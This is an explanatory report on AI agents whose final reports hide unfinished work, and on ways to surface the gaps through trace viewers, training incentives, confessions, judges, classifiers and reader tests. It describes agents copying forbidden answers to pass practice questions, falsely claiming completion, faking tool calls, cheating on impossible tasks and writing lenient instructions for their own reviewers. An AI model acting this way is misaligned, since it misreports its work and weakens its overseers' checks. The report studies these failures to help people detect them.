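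This is good evidence that layout affects how quickly people find a fact. It is weaker evidence about unfinished work, because participants learned from the questions what to look for and from the instructions where to find it. In one of the recorded sessions, an agent was asked to improve a set of instructions for answering medical questions, and it copied the answers to the practice questions into those instructions, which the task forbade. It scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the real test. Someone who asks whether the agent copied any answers can probably find out faster with AgentGUI, but a reader who sees the 100% and doesn't think to ask may not look.

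AgentGUI also has an automated "manager" that checks each part of a task against the record, which raises the question of how far to trust an automated judge.

### Options the agent set aside

Sometimes a report omits an important choice that the agent made without asking. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and engineers who use agents. One said they had discovered by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 cases instead of 2,000. Another described agents silently choosing one of five possible directions when the choice was a matter of taste.

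The Atlas system displays a long research session as a tree. The user's research question is at the root, and each step the agent took is a node. The branches show the directions the agent pursued, deferred, or ruled out. Selecting a deferred or ruled-out branch shows the agent's recorded reason, so a researcher can see, for example, that the agent dropped a topic because the existing literature left the question too vague.

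Fourteen researchers each reviewed one session in Atlas and another in an ordinary workspace with a chat window and a file viewer. Both sessions were about the participant's own research questions and lasted 84 minutes on average. A typical session contained about 22 deferred options and six ruled-out ones.

Participants rated how well they could tell what the agent had chosen, why, and what it had considered but not pursued. On a scale of 1 to 7, the median rating was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 with the ordinary workspace. All 14 preferred Atlas for this. The ordinary chat log contained the same deferred and ruled-out options, but participants often couldn't find them. Eight participants used the options in the tree as a list of things they might try next.

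These ratings measure how well people felt they understood the work. Suh and colleagues didn't measure whether participants understood it correctly or found more mistakes, and the third Magentic-UI study shows that confidence can rise without accuracy. One encouraging case comes from a week in which six of the participants used Atlas for their own research. The agent's chat summary had led one of them to believe that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended data.

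Atlas also depends on the agent to record its own choices. The agent must end certain steps with two or three "Deferred" lines and a reason for each, unless only one path was plausible. A choice that the agent never writes down, like the sample of 20, gets no branch. Requiring a fixed number may also lead the agent to list options it never seriously considered. One instruction is worth copying in other systems, though. If the agent tests an easier idea instead of one that matters more to the user's question, it must list the more important idea as deferred and explain why.

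Suh and colleagues expect that checking whether the agent met each requirement may matter more in jobs with a fixed specification. The payment upgrade is such a job, so the engineer probably needs the list of 36 items more than a tree. A few branches could still help, such as "Ruled out: testing payouts against a simulated database". If the agent records "Deferred: messages to the 12 owners", that entry belongs in the report's opening lines as well as in the tree.

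## Getting agents to disclose gaps, and checking reports automatically

Links and checklists help readers find what a report leaves out, but readers would need them less if agents disclosed the gaps in their work. Developers have tried to train agents to do this, and researchers have tested software that flags doubtful reports before a person reads them. How well either approach can work depends partly on why agents hide gaps.

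### How training can reward a false report

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader can be a person, a program that runs tests, or another language model.

Suppose the payment job is a training task and the grader reads only the final report. In two attempts, the agent messages none of the owners. In the first, it writes "All 12 services upgraded, and all owners informed." In the second, it admits that it messaged none of them. The first report sounds better, so the grader will probably give it the higher score. Training then shifts the agent away from the honest report and toward the false one.

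Whether bluffing pays depends on how often the grader catches it. Suppose a report of a finished job earns 1 point and an honest report of an unfinished job earns h points. The grader detects a false claim with probability q and then takes away P points. An agent that hasn't finished the job scores more on average by bluffing if:

(1 − q) − q × P > h

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for work accepted as complete and 0.3 points for honestly admitting a gap. With no penalty for false claims, bluffing scores higher on average unless the grader catches at least 70% of them. A penalty of 1 point for each false claim caught lowers that threshold to 35%. Raising the reward for admissions also helps, but if it gets too close to 1, the agent has little reason to do the work.

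These numbers are invented. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies the question with real training runs and gives a way to check in advance whether a reward will train a model to make claims it can't support. The experiments used small models on a synthetic task, a coding task and school maths, so the method may not carry over to large models doing open-ended work.

### Apparent success

The best-known account of this problem is *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt describes agents as seeking "apparent success", meaning they do what makes a job look finished, whether or not they have finished it. He suspects this comes from a jumble of habits that scored well in training, mainly on tasks where graders can't easily check the work. He doesn't think the agents plan to deceive anyone.

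In one example, Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rewrite a program so that it could do other work while waiting. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but never made the program use them, and it tested nothing. The existing tests still passed because they ran the old code. In its report, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When he asked whether it had made the change, it said it hadn't.

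When Greenblatt asked "did you complete the full instructions?" after other unfinished jobs too, the agent typically told him immediately that it hadn't. Asking that question after every long job therefore seems an easy precaution, but it doesn't always work. Greenblatt also set up software that let an agent stop only after it had written that the whole task was complete, and agents sometimes wrote this when it was false.

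The essay describes one person's experience, mostly with two models and on unusually large tasks that are hard to check. Greenblatt expects much less trouble in ordinary programming with a person closely involved, and he describes his explanations as guesses. But his main explanation has some support. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI said its o3 model made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

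If a grader reads only the report, that could explain why an agent hides a skipped step, but not why it skipped the step. One possible reason is cost. In *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026), Amazon scientist Aditya Singhal explains that human graders used to prefer long answers because they looked thorough. Long answers are expensive, so developers then pushed models to be concise, and a model pushed too far does less than the user asked.

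### Did training ever separate doing from claiming?

Smyth and colleagues also consider another possible explanation: the graders made no mistakes, but the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported. A model that had learned to do the work and report it would then score the same as one that had learned only to report that the work was done. The difference would appear later, when a user assigned a job long enough that doing the work took a lot of effort.

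Researchers could test the two explanations by training two copies of a model. One would train only on short tasks that it always finishes, graded from the log. The other would train on long tasks that it often leaves unfinished, graded only from the report. If the first copy overclaims on long jobs, easy training tasks are enough to cause the problem. If only the second does, the grader is the cause. Developers could also check their existing training records to see whether false claims about unfinished work scored higher than honest admissions.

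Another approach is to change what a model believes about its grader. A model that has learned to please graders should become more honest when it believes they reward honesty, while a model that has only learned to say its tasks are finished should change less. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues trained some copies of a model to believe that the grader rewarded finished tasks while the company's leaders wanted honesty, and other copies to believe the reverse.

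Late in reinforcement learning, the model's behaviour depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promises in only 9% of cases, far less often than when it believed the opposite. The difference was small in an earlier version of the model. The same pattern appeared in a task that the model could complete only by reporting falsified numbers.

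This favours the explanation that the grader is at fault, at least for models descended from o3. But neither task involved a final report on skipped work, and both explanations could be partly right. The result also suggests that tests of honesty can mislead, since a model may be honest only because it guesses it is being tested.

### What developers ask for

Developers' published principles call for honest reports. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, lists honesty about what Claude did and didn't do among the standards of a good professional. OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document for its models, counts it as a form of lying if a model deliberately withholds information that would materially change the user's understanding. By that standard, an agent that deliberately left the failed refunds tests out of "All 12 services upgraded" would be lying,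 even though the sentence is true.

Instructions for the closing message can lead an agent to understate gaps. In 2025, OpenAI published the instructions for the command-line version of Codex, its coding agent. The instructions called for very concise messages, normally no more than ten lines, and gave running the tests as an example of a next step the agent could offer. An agent that follows them may end with "Would you like me to run the tests?", which reveals that the tests haven't run but presents the gap as an optional extra. If the user had asked for tests, the report should open by saying that they haven't run.

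OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) reports that the company also trained Codex to cite the files it changed and the commands it ran. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks.) Like other links from claims to evidence, these citations can't point to a step the agent never took.

### Training on impossible tasks

In early tests of Codex, OpenAI found that the agent often claimed to have finished impossible tasks, such as changing code that didn't exist. The company responded by adding such tasks to the training. It altered real projects and built artificial ones so that, for example, a file the agent needed was missing, or the project wasn't the one the user's request assumed. The agent lost points for results that didn't match its actions and gained points for correctly acknowledging missing files, limits and uncertainty.

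The agent correctly stated that it couldn't complete such a task in 15% of cases before this training and in 85% afterwards. OpenAI ran this test itself, on artificial examples of the same general kind as the training tasks. The result therefore shows that agents can learn to admit this sort of failure, but not how well this carries over to real work or other kinds of failure.

It doesn't seem to extend to every kind of gap. The GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released after this work, still gave misleading reports on 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. A missing file is an obstacle, whereas nothing in OverclaimBench prevented the agent from opening the next file. In the payment job, an agent with this training might well report that the database had rejected its password but not mention the messages it could have sent.

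Smyth and colleagues doubt that a narrow correction can solve the problem, because they think the pressure to look finished is present throughout the later stage of training. They argue that graders need evidence from the log. But an agent that expects a grader to read the log has a reason to tamper with it, so the log is independent of the agent's account only if the agent can't write to it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

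### A second report, rewarded only for honesty

The final report has to please the user as well as be accurate. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), the company describes an experiment that gives honesty a channel of its own. After the model has answered, a system message asks it for a "confession", which contains:

- every instruction the answer should have followed, including unstated ones
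- an assessment of whether the answer followed each of them
- any uncertainties and difficult judgment calls

A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty and completeness, and that score has no effect on the reward for the answer. A model that cheated in its answer therefore loses no reward by admitting it, while a false confession would lower its confession score.

In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but some of the counts were wrong. In its confession, it marked this instruction as not followed.

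OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess 4.4% of the time. By OpenAI's wording, this is a share of all answers, so the share of violations left unconfessed depends on how often the model broke an instruction. If half of the answers broke one, the model failed to confess about 9% of its violations. If only a tenth did, it failed to confess 44%. The 4.4% figure is impressive only if violations were common, which they probably were, given the design of the tests.

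To test what happens when graders are poor, OpenAI ran a second experiment in which a weak model graded both the answers and the confessions. The trained model learned to fool the grader with its answers, which seemed to improve while they were getting worse. Over the same period its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it was confessing to nearly all of its violations. OpenAI thinks this happened because telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a story that will convince a grader. This fits Greenblatt's finding that agents that overstate what they've done often admit the gap as soon as he asks.

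For the payment job, a confession would look much like the table of 36 items, with "did not comply" beside the 12 messages. It would be useful only if someone reads it, because the method still allows the main answer to be misleading. The software around the agent could request a confession after every job and compare it with the final report. If the confession lists a failure that the report doesn't mention, the software can send the report back or put the failure at the top.

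A model also can't confess what it doesn't know. OpenAI found that most of the violations that confessions missed came from real confusion, such as over ambiguous instructions. An agent that mistakenly believes a queued message has arrived will honestly report no problem. The experiments were small, and OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept.

### What system cards measure

Developers now report on this behaviour in their system cards. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models report scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding work. Both developers measured their own models.

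Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that the company's alignment tests now also cover longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. It reports that Opus 5.5 has the best score yet on Anthropic's automated audit, which runs the model through thousands of simulated scenarios. Outside evaluators, including METR, also tested the model before its release. But the audit covers many kinds of behaviour, so a good overall score doesn't show how often the model hides a skipped step. Nor does the conclusion in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low, because an agent that is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe can still leave out the refunds tests.

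An even newer card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, describes a related fault. The model tended to overestimate how new its minor variations on existing research were, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's blog post about the card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

Greenblatt gives several reasons for caution about such cards. Anthropic's cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had led him to expect well-behaved models, but his experience was different. He suspects that companies improve their scores on the measures they happen to have, and that this doesn't always improve behaviour elsewhere. He also points out that misbehaviour is most common on tasks at the limit of a model's ability. If the test tasks stay the same while models get better, scores can improve even if the models behave as badly as before on their hardest tasks.

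He found one figure in the card for Mythos Preview especially worrying. The model cheated on impossible tasks about 20% of the time even when clearly told not to, a rate similar to that of earlier models.

### Claims of success that the database contradicts

A developer or company that uses many agents may want to check every report automatically. Advani tested how well software can do this on two collections of agent runs in which a program had already determined whether each task succeeded.

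The first collection is from tau2-bench, a test suite in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. In a typical false success, an agent tells a customer that their refund is on its way when the database contains no refund. Advani used word patterns to sort the agents' last messages in the 1,730 failed runs. Phrases such as "has been processed" counted as claims of success, and phrases such as "I'm unable to" or an offer to transfer the customer counted as honest failures. A person who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

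| Kind of task | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Shop | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Phone company | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

These percentages are shares of failed runs, and most runs succeeded. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of all claims of success were false, a much lower share than in OverclaimBench.

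The share of failures with a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Its written reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked, without a check of whether it had.

Agents may be less likely to claim that a phone works when the simulated customer can check it independently, which could explain the low rate for the phone company. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because only one of the three settings works this way and the 3% amounts to just 15 runs. The phone-company tasks may also end more often in a transfer to a human colleague, which the word patterns count as honest.

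The second collection, AppWorld, has agents carry out tasks in simulated apps, such as those for payments, music and shopping. When they finish, they record either "success" or "fail" in a database, so Advani didn't have to interpret their wording. Agents recorded success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had such a record. This figure excludes two agent designs that always recorded success when they finished. The models were older, such as GPT-4o.

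False claims made up a larger share of failures on the easiest AppWorld tasks (88.2%) than on the hardest (70.1%). But agents probably fail less often on easy tasks, so false claims could still be rarer there overall, which would be consistent with Greenblatt's impression that hard tasks are the problem.

### Judges that believe the agent

Companies often use a second language model to judge whether an agent has succeeded. Advani tested five models as judges on 295 of the customer-service runs, with five sets of instructions. A judge's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5.

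Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as the judge, got the best result, 0.64, when Advani removed the agent's last message. With the message included, the judge scored 0.58. A checklist of things to verify didn't help.

The judges also gave failed runs with an honest admission a higher failure score than failed runs with a confident claim, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both groups had failed, so an accurate judge would have rated them about the same. A developer who used such a judge as a grader in training would reward agents for bluffing, as in Greenblatt's account.

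Advani reports that judges also failed on AppWorld, with a best score of 0.54, but this test is less convincing. Advani asked judges whether the agent had completed its task, then measured how well their answers separated false successes from honest failures. None of these runs had completed the task, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored 0.5.

Greenblatt had similar trouble with AI reviewers. They described simple jobs reasonably well, but the agent's write-up sometimes persuaded them that it had achieved something it hadn't. They were much more likely to miss cheating if he didn't tell them what kind to look for. When an agent launched its own reviewer, it sometimes gave it instructions that made the review more lenient. It therefore makes sense for someone other than the agent to write the reviewer's instructions, and for the reviewer to see the request and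 the log before the final report, if it sees the report at all.

### Simple classifiers

Advani also trained much simpler programs to recognise false successes. They count words and pairs of words in a run, give more weight to the unusual ones, and learn which tend to go with false claims. On customer-service tasks they hadn't been trained on, they scored about 0.83, clearly better than any of the judges. A far larger language model that Advani trained for the same purpose did no better. The simple programs take about a thousandth of a second per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

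One of the study's comparisons exaggerates this advantage. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. But the published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test and about 45% in the judge's, so even a perfect judge could have caught at most about 22% of them. The scores of 0.83 and 0.64 are a fairer comparison, because they don't depend on how common false successes are.

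On AppWorld, the classifiers scored as high as 0.95, but again only at separating false claims of success from honest reports of failure. An engineer can do that without a classifier, by checking whether the agent claimed success or failure. It is harder to separate false claims of success from true ones, and the AppWorld test couldn't measure this because it contained no successful runs.

The classifiers have practical limits too. Half of the runs they flagged at the 10% setting were false alarms. A classifier trained on airline tasks and used on shop tasks, or the reverse, scored only about 0.69, although adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting raised this to around 0.8. When Advani rewrote honest messages in a confident style, 20–25% of both the classifiers' and the judges' verdicts changed. An agent trained to avoid the classifier's alarms might learn to change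 its wording instead of reporting more accurately.

A classifier is therefore most useful for deciding which of many reports a person should read first. When a mistake would be serious, Advani recommends checking the state of the system directly, as with the library versions in the payment job.

### Noticing what isn't there

A judge that checks a report for omissions has to notice missing text, and language models have been bad at this. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models two versions of each document, one complete and one with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences, and pull requests. In the pull requests, the researchers removed only lines that recorded a code change.

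They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of missing lines that a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct:

F1 = 2 × (share found × share correct) ÷ (share found + share correct)

For example, suppose ten lines are missing, and a model lists eight lines, four of which are right. It found 40% of the missing lines, and 50% of its answers are correct, so its F1 is about 44%. A model can't get a high score by listing every line in the document, because most of its answers would be wrong.

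| Model | Poems | Numbers | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% |
| o3-mini | 65.0% | 78.1% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3% | 57.5% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 48.1% | 39.4% |

No model scored above 40.0% on the pull requests, which are the closest of the three to an agent's work. The documents weren't especially long, and the models were given both versions. When the task was to find inserted lines instead of missing ones, the three models tested scored almost 100% on poems and at least 86% on pull requests. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, so a single omission in an otherwise good report may be harder to find than several.

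Fu and colleagues suggest this happens because a language model processes a text by giving more or less attention to each piece of it, and a gap leaves no piece to attend to. To test this, they put a marker such as "missing line" wherever they had removed something, and scores rose by 35.7% on average. Extended reasoning raised scores by only 7.9%, and the models wrote about 8,000 extra tokens (words or parts of words) to achieve it.

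All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do much better. But the fact-checking agent tested in 2026 also had trouble recognising missing evidence, so the weakness may partly remain. A report also differs from a copy with lines removed because it describes the work in new words, so a judge has to decide whether "informed the teams" covers all 12 owners.

The result with the markers suggests a way to make the judge's job easier. Software can go through the 36 requested items and ask the model about each in turn, such as "What does the report tell the reader about messaging the owner of payouts?" Checking for one specific item is much easier for the model than noticing that 12 messages are missing when asked only "What does this report leave out?" If the model answers "nothing" for an unfinished item, the software can return the report to the agent.

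## Testing whether readers notice the gaps

A report can mention every unfinished step, pass every automatic check, and still leave readers believing that the job is finished. The only way to find out is to give the report to readers and see what they decide. A team that designs reports can run this test itself, using logs of its agents' past jobs.

### Building the test reports

The test compares two formats, A and B, which could be the two styles of report on the payment job. Format A would put the gaps under "Environment notes", and format B would put them in the first sentence and in a "Not done" field.

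1. Collect about 20 real jobs with complete logs, and turn each request into a list of steps.
2. Produce two versions of each job, one with a single material gap and one without. Some logs already contain a gap, and the agent can finish those jobs to supply the other version. For the rest, break something and run the job again. A wrong password for the test database will stop the payouts tests, and the log will still be genuine.
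3. Write up each version in both formats from the same facts, which makes 80 reports.
4. Randomly assign each reader to one format. Each reads two reports on different jobs, one with a gap and one without, in random order and with the original request beside each.

With 60 readers per format, three people read each report. If every reader were given a report on the payment job instead, the result might hold only for that job.

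Testing with two versions of a report is useful because they differ in little besides the gap. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tested omission-detection software on 80 such pairs of summaries, in which one summary covered a particular fact and the other left it out.

Planting an omission takes more than deleting a sentence. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each consisting of an intact note and a copy with one planted error. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 passed a check by a panel of AI models. Most of the others failed because the fact remained elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. An agent's report with a summary and a table has the same problem, so someone should search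 the whole report for remaining mentions of the fact that was removed.

The reports of supposedly complete jobs need checking too, because a careful reader who finds a real gap in one will be counted as having raised a false alarm. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with the consultation transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note.

It also helps to write down what makes a gap material before choosing which gaps to test. When two AI models graded how much the same missing details mattered, their agreement was barely above chance (kappa 0.18). Agreement was higher (kappa 0.66) in a comparison that used a written guide, but the models and missing details were also different.

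### Asking for a decision first

The first question after each report should be "What would you do next?" For the payment job, the answers could include deploying all 12 services, deploying only some, returning the job to the agent, and checking something first. Readers should answer this for both reports before anyone asks them whether a step is missing.

The test should ask readers what they would do next before it asks "Is anything missing?", because that question alerts them to possible gaps. An engineer who was about to deploy everything will look again after reading it, and won't make the decision they would have made at work. They will also search the next report for gaps, so it no longer tests whether they notice gaps unprompted.

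Psychologists have the same difficulty when they study inattentional blindness, in which people busy with one task fail to notice something unexpected in plain sight, most famously a person in a gorilla suit walking through a basketball game. Once participants have been asked whether they noticed anything unusual, they expect something odd, so each person can supply only one useful trial. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) therefore tested 25,000 people once each in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*.

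Their results also give a reason not to rely on a single yes-or-no question. In one experiment, people judged which arm of a cross was longer while an unexpected red line appeared nearby. Afterwards, 28.6% said they hadn't noticed anything unusual, but 63.6% of those people correctly said whether the line had been on the left or right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some people seem to say "no" when they are unsure. The displays lasted a fifth of a second, so readers of a report may behave differently, but a follow-up question takes little effort to add.

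Once both decisions are in, the remaining questions can go in this order, with the reports closed:

1. "Did the agent leave any requested step unfinished? If so, which?"
2. "How sure are you, from 1 to 7?"
3. "Did the payouts tests run?", with "the report didn't make that clear" as one of the answers.

The question about payouts comes last because it names the gap. Readers of the version without a gap get it as well.

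The introduction to the test needs the same care. In the third Magentic-UI study, described in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, participants imagined that they had given the agent the task and come back after it finished. That setup suits a test of whether readers notice gaps, but participants also knew they had to judge whether the answer was correct. To test noticing, researchers should ask participants only what they would do with the work.

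### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Gaps noticed | Of the readers whose report had a gap, the share who named it |
| False alarms | Of the readers whose report had no gap, the share who said a step was unfinished |
| Acting on the gap | Of the readers whose report had a gap, the share whose decision dealt with it, for example by holding back payouts |
| Time | The median time from opening a report to making the decision |
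| Confidence when wrong | The average confidence of readers who missed the gap |

Whether readers act on the gap is the measure closest to a report's purpose. A reader may remember that the payouts tests never ran and still choose to deploy the service, perhaps because the report made the problem sound minor. This measure needs to be paired with the share of readers who hold back finished work. Tests of whether people recognise phishing, or fraudulent email, have used this approach. *It's the deceiver and the receiver* gave participants 20 phishing emails and 20 genuine ones and scored them on how they would respond to each.

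Recording readers' confidence is useful because a better-looking display can raise it without helping them find more errors, as seems to have happened in the third Magentic-UI study.

### Better discrimination or more suspicion?

Suppose that 60 people read reports in each format, with these invented results:

| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps noticed | 21 of 60 (35%) | 45 of 60 (75%) |
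| False alarms | 3 of 60 (5%) | 9 of 60 (15%) |

The share of gaps that readers noticed was 40 percentage points higher with Format B (95% confidence interval about 24 to 56 points), but these readers also raised three times as many false alarms. Putting a red banner reading "This report may be incomplete" on every report could raise both numbers without helping readers tell finished jobs from unfinished ones.

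Signal detection theory separates the two effects. It can be used wherever people have to tell two types of thing apart, according to Stanislaw and Todorov's *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999). The theory assumes that every report gives its reader some impression that work is missing. This impression varies in strength but is stronger on average when there is a gap. The reader says there is a gap when the impression passes their personal threshold.

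Two numbers describe the result. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions from the two kinds of report, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold, and a lower c means that readers report gaps more readily. If H is the share of gaps noticed and F is the share of false alarms:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

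The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. Spreadsheets have it built in. For the two formats:

- **Format A:** d′ = z(0.35) − z(0.05) = −0.385 + 1.645 = 1.26, and c is about 1.02.
- **Format B:** d′ = z(0.75) − z(0.15) = 0.674 + 1.036 = 1.71, and c is about 0.18.

A d′ of 0 would mean that readers were guessing. Format B has the higher d′, but its readers were also much more willing to report a gap. If they had discriminated only as well as readers of Format A and still raised false alarms on 15% of complete reports, they would have noticed about 35 of the 60 gaps. So this willingness could account for about 14 of the 24 extra gaps they noticed, and better discrimination for the other 10.

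Even that split is uncertain. If we treat all the answers as independent, the difference in d′ is 0.45, with a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 1.3, which includes zero. The test shows that people notice more gaps with Format B, but not that the format helps them tell the two kinds of report apart. At the same rates, the interval would exclude zero only with nearly 200 readers per format. The fall in c is clearer, with an interval from about 0.4 to 1.2.

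If nobody raises a false alarm, z(F) is infinite and the formula fails. Nartker and colleagues avoided this by adding 0.5 to each of the four counts (gaps noticed, gaps missed, false alarms and correct "no" answers) before calculating the shares.

### What the rates mean for 100 reports

A team choosing a format also needs to know the consequences of each kind of mistake. Suppose the team receives 100 reports, 20 of them have a gap, and readers do as well as they did in the test.

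| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps noticed | 7 | 15 |
| Gaps missed | 13 | 5 |
| Needless checks of finished work | 4 | 12 |

Format B prevents eight missed gaps but causes eight more needless checks. If a check takes five minutes, the needless ones add 40 minutes of work. A shop with customers should readily accept that, even though the test couldn't establish that Format B makes readers better at telling reports with gaps from complete ones.

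As gaps become rarer, Format B adds more needless checks for each missed gap it prevents. If only two of the 100 reports had a gap, Format B would prevent about one missed gap and add about ten needless checks. Its readers would raise about 16 alarms, only one or two of them real.

Software that checks reports has the same problem. Errors are uncommon in radiology reports, which limits the share of an AI proofreader's alarms that can be right, according to *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework* (2025). In its test of 1,000 reports, adding separate steps to extract the relevant text and recheck suspected errors cut the number of reports a person had to review from 192 to 88, without compromising detection.

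### How many omissions people find

The best measurement of people looking for omissions comes from medicine. In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians completed 75 reviews of AI-written summaries of consultations and hospital stays. They were given the source text and asked to highlight important content that the summary had left out. The omissions were the AI's own rather than planted.

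In 38 of the reviews, the clinicians worked without help. They found an average of 50.4% of the omissions and took 11.4 minutes per review. In the other 37, software had marked source sentences that seemed important and missing from the summary.

| | Without help | With marked sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions the clinicians highlighted | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Omissions highlighted or marked by the software | 50.4% | 79.0% |
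| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The rise to 79.0% overstates how much the clinicians improved, because it counts every omission the software marked, whether or not the clinician did anything about it. The software's marks alone covered 56.7% of omissions. The share that clinicians found themselves rose by about ten points, which could be chance (p = 0.08). These figures also don't distinguish between clinicians getting better at recognizing real omissions and simply suspecting omissions more often.

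Another AI model, GPT-5, labeled which omissions were real. For the hospital summaries, its labels matched those of two clinicians almost as well as the clinicians' labels matched each other (F1 of 0.80 compared with 0.85). Both scores were lower for the consultations (0.66 and 0.72), so some of the omissions counted as missed may be content that a reasonable doctor would leave out.

Still, these readers missed about half of the missing content, even though they knew some was missing, had the source in front of them and spent 11 minutes on each summary. An engineer who spends 15 seconds on a report has no warning that anything is missing. But the source for a hospital stay averaged 115 sentences, and "upgrade, test, notify" is much easier to keep in mind.

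Other studies report higher detection rates. According to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, Gertz and colleagues planted errors in 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of them, and less senior doctors caught 80.0%. But the errors included spelling mistakes and mix-ups of left and right as well as omissions, and a reader can spot a spelling mistake without knowing anything about the patient. Fox and colleagues cite a different study in which doctors reviewing notes caught planted omissions about as often as objective errors. People who set out to review a document may therefore be fairly good at finding what is missing, which is another reason to test readers who haven't been told to review it.

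AI judges often miss omissions even when reviewing is their only task. Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs on pairs of notes, one intact and one with a planted error. The judges gave the flawed note the lower score 79–94% of the time when the error was something added or altered, but only 50–63% of the time when it was an omission, where guessing would give 50%.

Judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. When Fox and colleagues ran this as a series of separate steps, it caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and falsely flagged 2.7% of the intact ones. A single long prompt with the same procedure caught 36.9% and falsely flagged 6.2%. Both had a d′ of about 1.2, so the prompt caught more mainly because it flagged notes more readily. The false alarms amount to about three and seven of 112 notes, so neither d′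 is precise. Readers therefore can't assume that an agent's report is complete just because software checked it item by item and found nothing missing.

### How such a test can mislead

A test overestimates how much people notice if the participants know what it is for. In *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, participants knew in advance that some of the emails were phishing. This is a fair test of how well people can tell phishing from other emails, but it doesn't show how many phishing emails they would catch in their own inbox. The invitation to a test of agents' reports should describe it as a study of how people use reports, and participants can learn about the gaps afterwards.

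Gaps are also more common in most tests than in ordinary use. *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports* used 120 reports, 100 of which had planted errors. Half of the reports in the protocol above have a gap. People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, so the protocol probably overstates how often readers would notice gaps in either format. The comparison between the formats could also change if readers learn to skip a "Not done" field that is usually empty. A longer test, with ten reports per reader and a gap in only one, would be closer to ordinary use but would need five times as many readings to get the same number of gaps.

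A gap that almost everyone notices can't show which format is better. Test designers also plant the gaps they can think of, such as a failed test run. They are less likely to think of an agent that used version 6.0 of a library, without saying so, when the engineer meant 5.4. Taking gaps from real logs partly avoids this problem. A trial with ten people will show which gaps are too easy and which nobody could find. OverclaimBench used a model to check its planted defects.

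The easiest mistake is to treat readers' preference for a format as evidence that they notice its gaps. In a study described in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, health professionals preferred a chatbot's answers to patients' questions over doctors' answers in 78.6% of their evaluations, but the chatbot's answers were much longer, and the ratings didn't measure whether any patient would have been better off. *For the record* reports that reviewers often prefer clinical notes drafted by AI and rate them highly for thoroughness, although such notes can have omissions serious enough to change a patient's treatment.

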